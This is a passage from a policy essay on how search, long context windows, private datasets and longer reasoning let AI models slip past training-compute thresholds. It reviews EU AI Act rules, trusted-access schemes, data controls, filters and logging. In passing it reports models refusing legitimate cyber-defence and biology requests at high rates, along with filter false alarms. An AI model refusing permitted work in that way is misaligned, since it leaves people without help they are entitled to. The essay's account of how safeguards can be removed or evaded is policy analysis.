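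The Act's Annex XIII, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Annex XIII*, requires the Commission to consider the type of input and output, with "biological sequences" as an example, and the tools a model "has access to". The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions tools. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, though it calls its views on AI agents preliminary. A model with a search engine could therefore come under the stricter rules without reaching 10^25 FLOP.

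The Act also takes some account of long context windows. *Annex XII* requires providers to document a model's maximum input size, including its context window, for companies that build products on it. The Commission's guidelines advise providers seeking an exemption for a model above the compute threshold to report its expected tool use and context length. The Commission therefore accepts that both can affect capability, but its advice applies only to models that already exceed the threshold.

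Ansari's claim is therefore accurate about the thresholds but too broad as a description of the European regime. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, so a provider that adds web search after release has to consider what search makes possible. The provider of a model below the threshold has no such duty unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

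Designation may still do little about the risk from information supplied at test time. To designate a model, the Commission must find it equivalent to the most advanced ones, and a mediocre model that becomes dangerous only with a particular dataset is unlikely to qualify. The reference to biological sequences also has limited scope, because the rules cover only general-purpose models. The guidelines exclude a model that can only play chess or predict the weather, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model that handles only proteins would presumably be excluded too, so the revoked American order covered a kind of model that the AI Act probably doesn't.

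The European Commission can change the compute threshold or add others through a delegated act, without passing a new law. According to a press account of an internal note, cited in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of the AI Act in July and left the threshold at 10^25.

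### One model in four configurations

Suppose a European company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model with a context window of 8,000 tokens, for example one with 20 billion parameters trained on about 8 trillion tokens. The Commission treats language models above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose in most cases, so the company needs a copyright policy, a public summary of its training data and usually some technical documentation. It has none of the duties for systemic risk. Its training compute is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold.

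The company first lengthens the window to 128,000 tokens, which takes another 3% of the original compute. It then uses another 3% to train the model to search the web, about the most that DR Tulu's reinforcement learning could have used. A customer then connects the model to 50 million tokens of unpublished biological results. Indexing them with the small encoder from the earlier example takes 10^16 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the model's training compute.

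| Configuration | Compute that counts (FLOP) | Status under the AI Act | What it can newly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.00 × 10^24 | General-purpose, with no presumption of systemic risk | Answer from its weights and short inputs |
| Longer window added | 1.03 × 10^24 | Unchanged | Read a whole book or many source files at once, though less reliably than a short passage |
| Public search added | 1.06 × 10^24 | Unchanged, but access to tools could support designation | Look up new software flaws and rare facts |
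| Private collection added | 1.06 × 10^24 | Unchanged | Answer questions about unpublished results |

Models of roughly this size can make good use of search. Alibaba built its search agent on a version of Qwen3 that uses 3.3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. That training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 7% of the threshold, excluding the comparatively small amount used for search training. The agent still scored higher on BrowseComp than GPT-5.5 did without search.

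The private collection is harder to assess. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test had about a thirtieth of the example model's training compute and could still find answers in biology abstracts. The example model could almost certainly do the same with the customer's files, if it didn't refuse. It is much less certain whether it could combine hundreds of unpublished experiments into something new.

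If the Commission designated the model after the company added search, the company would have to test the model and reduce its risks. It could test with the kinds of documents that customers might supply. But it might never learn of this customer's collection, especially if customers run the model on their own computers. The customer hasn't modified the model and so doesn't become its provider.

### Reasoning tokens and training compute

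Ord argues that test-time computation could undermine training-compute thresholds in two ways. A developer can keep a model's training compute low and have it reason for longer. A developer can also use a model's long reasoning to produce high-quality training data for a better model of similar size, which then produces better data in turn. The European guidelines partly address the second route, because they count the compute used to generate private training data toward the threshold. They exempt publicly accessible data, so the loop could still raise capability by more than one would expect from the official compute figure.

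In August 2026, a governance fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tested the first part on published results. The fellow grouped models by estimated training compute and compared their scores with the number of tokens they wrote. Models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while those trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed about 1.6 million.

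MIRI's analysis estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten takes about 25 times (10^1.4) as many tokens, but its two token counts give a ratio of about 14 (10^1.16). Both figures fall within an earlier estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson that the same saving takes 10 to 100 times more computation at test time.

This exchange rate is consistent with Ord's example. If it takes 10^1.4 times as many tokens to replace each factor of ten in training compute, writing 10,000 times as many tokens would replace about 700 times as much training compute, compared with 1,000 in his example. The stronger evidence against his example is that longer reasoning had diminishing returns among models from every half-year period, and scores stopped rising beyond some point. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. A model trained with 10^24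 FLOP would probably stop improving long before it wrote 10,000 times as many tokens.

The data are limited, and many of the training figures are estimates. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation, because large models use more computation per token than small ones. The tests come mostly from mathematics and science, and the analysis leaves out repeated attempts checked by a program, where Ord expects some of the largest gains.

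Even with better data, the analysis would be little help in measuring the effect of supplied information, because it counts the tokens a model generates without accounting for the facts in its input. A model that has stopped improving with longer reasoning can still improve if someone gives it a document with the missing fact.

One test in the analysis, AA Long Context Reasoning, involves long documents. On this test, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to match those trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. Training compute therefore still affects how efficiently a model uses what it reads. But every model had the same documents, so the test doesn't measure how much the documents helped.

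### Loopholes and first filters

Pistillo and Villalobos treat ways around a threshold as legal loopholes that lawmakers can close. The Commission's guidelines already close some of them. A developer that merges existing models, or starts training from another model's weights, must count the compute that produced those weights. This covers much of what Pistillo and Villalobos call model reuse and expansion. But a developer can still train a model on a parent model's outputs without counting the compute used to train the parent.

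Regulators can police reuse and expansion in this way because both involve a large amount of training that can be added to the total. Supplying information to a model involves no comparable training. Counting the 10^16 FLOP for the customer's index would not change any model's legal status, and counting the compute used to read the files would mostly identify popular services. A rule that covers the private collection would have to be based on something other than the amount of computation.

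A very strict rule could cover more context extensions. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, supervise those above 10^22 FLOP, and prohibit post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. The million-token extension of the 70-billion-parameter example took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would be prohibited if it counted as post-training. The training runs for O'Brien and colleagues' models would be supervised, since each took 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Enforcing the agreement still wouldn't reveal when someone adds a new document to a model's input.

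Heim and Koessler want capability tests to follow the first filter, which is based on training compute. If the filter selects a harmless model, the tests can show that it needs few safeguards. But they can't correct the filter's failure to select a dangerous model, because nobody has to test a model that the filter missed.

That weakness matters more for some tasks than for others. In 2024, a compute threshold looked like a reasonable filter for software exploitation, because descriptions of flaws helped GPT-4 but not weaker models. But a very small model was enough to answer a question from one biology abstract. A threshold low enough to include that model would also cover many firms with no dangerous products, which Heim and Koessler wanted to avoid by setting a high threshold.

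Hooker is harsher, calling current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that governments never justified the choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised data, already appear in much smaller models. Ansari is closer to Heim and Koessler. He considers thresholds a useful first check but wants further rules for models in use. None of them rejects closer examination of dangerous models, so they disagree mainly about how often the first check misses one.

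### If supplied information helps every model

A defender of thresholds could reply that retrieval and long context windows are available for almost all models. If they improve every model equally, the models trained with the most compute will still be the most capable, so a regulator that examines those models is still examining the right ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether supplied information improves all models equally. Retrieval helped the RETRO models about equally at every size, but the Kalamang examples helped Gemini much more than Llama, and small models have more to gain from looking up obscure facts. Supplied information can therefore widen or narrow the differences between models.

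Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on a test of how well they help with a dangerous task, and the help becomes a serious concern at 75. Supplied documents raise each score by 20 points. The ranking stays the same, but the second model now scores 80, above the level of concern, and a training-compute threshold set to catch only the third model still misses it.

A threshold that moves as models improve can miss the risk if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability. OpenAI's High rating for biology is meant to mark such a level. A pathogen doesn't become less harmful because better models exist. The AI Act, however, defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission's guidelines state that this isn't a fixed level. As the best models improve, a model could fall out of the category while remaining just as useful to a novice.

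Relative ability matters more in cyber security. If defenders with the best models find and repair a flaw first, an attacker with a weaker model may have nothing left to exploit. But unpatched computers stay vulnerable to any model good enough to use the flaw. Ranking models also helps a regulator with few staff decide which to examine first.

Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that moves each year to a chosen percentile of newly released models, and basing it on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. If all models improved equally, the percentile would pick out the same ones as before, so it wouldn't help the regulator in the example. The index could help if it included tests with search and long documents, and if a high enough score brought a model under the rules regardless of its rank.

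Private data is a problem even for a regulator that tests every model, because a model may be dangerous only when its user has a restricted dataset. The model's training compute and its scores on standard tests are the same whether or not the user has that data.

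## What can be controlled when information enters after training

A developer can test a model with the kinds of search, documents and input length that customers will have, though not with their private files. Other controls apply later, to the collections a model can search, the data itself and the service that runs the model.

### Testing with the tools and documents a model will have

Companies can follow the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how signatories should test models with systemic risk. Tests must give the model at least the tools and software that the developer expects it to have in use, so a model that will search the web must be tested with web search. They must also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. Researchers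 call this elicitation, because it tries to bring out everything a model can do.

Testing has to continue after release. Developers run quick tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as an increase in inference compute or a new group of users. If a new tool would materially change what the model can do, the developer must complete a new risk assessment before offering the tool to customers. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

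The Code's examples of such changes include tools and inference compute. Longer context windows and new collections for retrieval are not among the examples, but they would also count if they materially changed the model's capabilities. Changes that nobody makes deliberately are harder to handle. A model with web search can read about a software flaw announced this morning, even though its developer has changed nothing. Signatories must also respond to developments that undermine their earlier tests, but they can do so only if they notice them.

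A developer can test a model with harmless technical documents newer than its training data instead of a customer's files. It might compare the model with no documents, with web search and with the substitute documents, testing each with short and long inputs and with safeguards on and off. This gives 12 combinations, and one more optional tool would double the number. The comparison would show how much the documents add to the model's ability and whether it still refuses harmful requests when it has them.

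Published testing methods have concentrated on computation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' tests with the Code, lists methods such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both methods vary how much computation the model uses but not what it reads.

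Many developers also have their own safety policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that every policy it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons. Developers committed to test whether a model was approaching a threshold and, if it was, to secure its weights and add safeguards to its deployment. A threshold can cover a model that becomes dangerous only with search, provided the model is tested with search and the test's answers aren't online.

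According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, so most developers of smaller models don't have to run these tests.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a separate collection

A filtered model can still use information supplied to it. As O'Brien and colleagues suggest, a company that keeps its weights private could benefit from this by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data and putting it in a separate collection that only trusted users can search.

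When a vetted vaccine researcher asks a question, the software would check the researcher's permissions, search the restricted collection and add the best passages to the model's input. For everyone else it would search only the open collections. The check has to happen before the model receives the passages, because a model may repeat anything in its input. The company could withdraw one user's access or delete one document without retraining the model. Retrieval would then act as a safeguard, because ordinary users would have a model that can't supply the dangerous facts from its training or retrieve them from the company's restricted collection.

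Permissions on what a model can search work only if a company runs the model. Anyone who downloads open weights decides what the model can search, and the developer can't check who that person is. O'Brien and colleagues note that the risks of an open-weight model depend partly on the resources and goals of people outside the developer's control. If the training data was filtered, those people must still obtain the missing material themselves, so the protection depends on who holds the data. Even on a company's own service, permissions cover only the company's collections, so files that users upload need a separate filter.

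The evidence for this arrangement is indirect, because the open-book test used simple questions about single abstracts. A filtered model might lack the background knowledge to interpret a restricted collection, which could leave trusted users with a less useful model than one trained on everything.

### Trusted access to models

The schemes that companies launched in 2026 mostly restrict access to the model rather than to the document collection. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model with extra ability in biology that OpenAI offers only to organisations that pass a review. These organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments. OpenAI began with business customers in the United States in April and opened the scheme to eligible organisations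 worldwide in September.

At the same time, OpenAI released a free add-on that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. So OpenAI restricts the specialised model and leaves retrieval open, which is the reverse of what O'Brien and colleagues suggested. That is reasonable if the data are already public and the ability to interpret them is scarce. But the add-on helps ordinary models find and use public biological data, so those models' safeguards have to work when such data are in the input.

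OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies, tested the restricted model GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences and compared it with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile for predicting what sequences do, and around the 84th for generating new ones. Selecting the best of ten overstates how well the model does on a typical attempt. Still, the result suggests that a specialised model could give considerable uplift to someone who holds private biological data, which is a reason to check who uses such a model.

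OpenAI launched its cyber access scheme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check to get fewer refusals in security work. In April, OpenAI added tiers with more checks and gave users in the highest tiers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for security tasks. Anthropic was more restrictive, giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

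In August, OpenAI divided its wider programme for defenders, Daybreak, into two tiers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities and checking patches, and Daybreak Red covers more advanced defence and some offensive tasks. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cyber security more widely. Members must also accept continuous monitoring and a binding agreement, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. Since September, they have also needed a physical security key to log in.

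In a test reported in the same article, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of cyber requests with its ordinary safeguards and about 2% in the Daybreak Blue version, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, answered 57.3%. These figures show how many more requests a specialised model will answer, but not whether the vetting admits the right people. The schemes also leave public notices and patches available to everyone, including people who run open-weight models.

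### Restricting the data itself

Data controls can reduce the risk from every model, including open-weight models and models that don't exist yet. In the earlier example of private data, where one person in a thousand could get a dataset, the uplift averaged over everyone was 0.01 percentage points. If better security cut that to one person in ten thousand, the average uplift would fall to 0.001 points, whichever model people used.

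*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield and Berke, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data. It assigns types of data to levels by how much they would probably contribute to dangerous capabilities if someone trained an AI model on them. Higher-risk levels would have stricter technical restrictions, and separate rules would govern newly created data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) makes the wider case for data controls, which an international group of more than 100 researchers has endorsed. The proposal grew out of the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA research.

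A ranking of data by how much it adds in training may not suit data supplied to a finished model. A set of 50 laboratory measurements might be too small to train a model but still useful in its input, while a large collection of sequences might be useful for training but not as input. Regulators could ask how much each type of data would add to a model in training, and how much it would help a person who gave it to a finished model. Researchers have much better evidence on the first question, from experiments such as Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models.

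The main objection is that researchers constantly reuse one another's data, and every application form or secure computer system slows them down, especially in small laboratories. Delays would do the most harm during an outbreak, when scientists around the world need data about a new pathogen within days and the same data might be unusually sensitive. A workable scheme would therefore need a fast emergency procedure, agreed in advance.

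According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the proposal's supporters answer that most biological data would stay open and only the small part that materially increases the potential for misuse would be restricted. Existing policy leaves some room for this. American guidance on federally funded research favours open repositories but allows limits to protect sensitive data, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025).

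The other objection is that much of the data is already public, and nobody can take back the copies. Maiwald and colleagues, for instance, needed few resources to undo their filtering with public viral proteins. This is a strong argument against restricting old sequences, but a weaker one against protecting new data. Experiments that measure how changes to a virus affect its behaviour produce new information, and the laboratory can decide how to store it before anyone else has a copy.

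A related proposal is to base access to each biological tool on its risk. Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello recommend this in a framework from NTI, a security organisation, which *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares with the data controls. Tiered access could limit the use of a powerful protein model with public sequences, which data controls can't do. But nobody can enforce it on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

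Data controls are much less suitable for cyber risk. Keeping a vulnerability notice secret for longer would also hide it from defenders, and the patch itself can reveal the flaw to an agent.

### Filters and records kept by service providers

A company that runs a model can block some websites from the model's search results, check retrieved passages and uploaded files before the model reads them, and check the answer before the user sees it. The Code of Practice lists filters on inputs and outputs among its examples of safeguards.

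A document filter can stop a passage that states something dangerous outright. It would miss the cases An and colleagues found in which a model gave a dangerous answer from harmless documents, so the company needs to check the answer as well. O'Brien and colleagues note that input filters can greatly reduce the success of attacks but are unlikely to stop all of them.

Filters also interfere with legitimate work, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 10,000 harmless requests and 9 or 10 dangerous ones, so only about one in a thousand flagged requests would be dangerous. Virologists and security researchers would probably receive far more than their share of these false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports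 that many defenders have faced high refusal rates, which is why companies combine strict filters for the public with exceptions for verified users.

Ansari surveys more broadly what service providers could do. His taxonomy contains 20 mechanisms for governing AI at test time: six that monitor use, seven that verify what happened and seven that enforce limits. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already sells or runs the underlying technology. He considers each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the company deploying it, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it or builds software around it. The table shows his ratings for five mechanisms that bear on information supplied after training.

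| Mechanism | What it could do about supplied information | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens per request | Show that an input was long | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Identifying accounts and tracing requests | Link a request to a customer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Logging retrieved sources and citations | Show which documents an answer drew on | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
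| Filtering outputs | Block a dangerous answer | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Authorising tools and isolating them | Limit what the model can search or run | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

All five are among the 15 with a commercial basis. Logging of retrieved sources is the most directly relevant, and it is the only one of the 15 that Ansari doesn't rate as adequate against any adversary. Three major providers offer such logs, but a deployer could alter them without leaving a trace. They are therefore more useful for investigating an honest company's customer than for checking the company itself.

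No mechanism in the taxonomy is adequate against a capable state that deploys a model itself, because the state would control the computers, the filters and the records. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside the model, though a provider's controls outside it, such as account checks, can remain in place. Ansari assigned the ratings himself, and a second person who rated seven of the mechanisms agreed with him exactly on five. His evidence that a mechanism is available comes mainly from four companies' documentation, which can show that a product exists but not how much harm it prevents.

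According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of the logs. An investigator who learned of a suspicious project six months later might therefore find no logs of it.

Longer records would reduce privacy. Ansari points out that monitoring every request intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run does. Retrieval logs are especially intrusive because they list what someone has been reading. The document titles in a hospital's log could reveal a patient's diagnosis, and a company's log could reveal an unpatched flaw in its systems. Samwald and colleagues suggest privacy-preserving logging as one way to monitor models after release. For instance, a provider could store document identifiers without the text and let an auditor look up particular entries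 only with good reason.

### Declared inference budgets

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that providers declare the most reasoning a customer can set for one call to a model. Evaluators would then run dangerous-capability tests at that maximum, and auditors could check the declaration using signed technical specifications and detailed logs. The poster's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the European threshold, but matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

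A limit on each call doesn't limit a whole task. If the declared maximum were 20,000 reasoning tokens per call, an agent that made 200 calls could use 4 million. The poster acknowledges that one task can involve hundreds of calls, so tests would also need to cover complete tasks. Declarations also depend on a provider that controls the computers. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi suggests publishing the information in the model's documentation, but this wouldn't bind anyone who downloads the weights.

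A budget also doesn't show what information someone supplies. Attaching a short notice about a new software flaw could change what the model can do without changing the declared budget. Caparelli Piochi's own example of a cyber agent looks up current vulnerability notices, which the budget wouldn't record.

The poster's proposal to keep full reasoning records for high-risk uses comes closer, provided the records include the search results and files that the model read. A declaration could also list the available tools and the maximum input length, so that evaluators know what to test. Even with both additions, a regulator would not know in advance what a customer's files contain.
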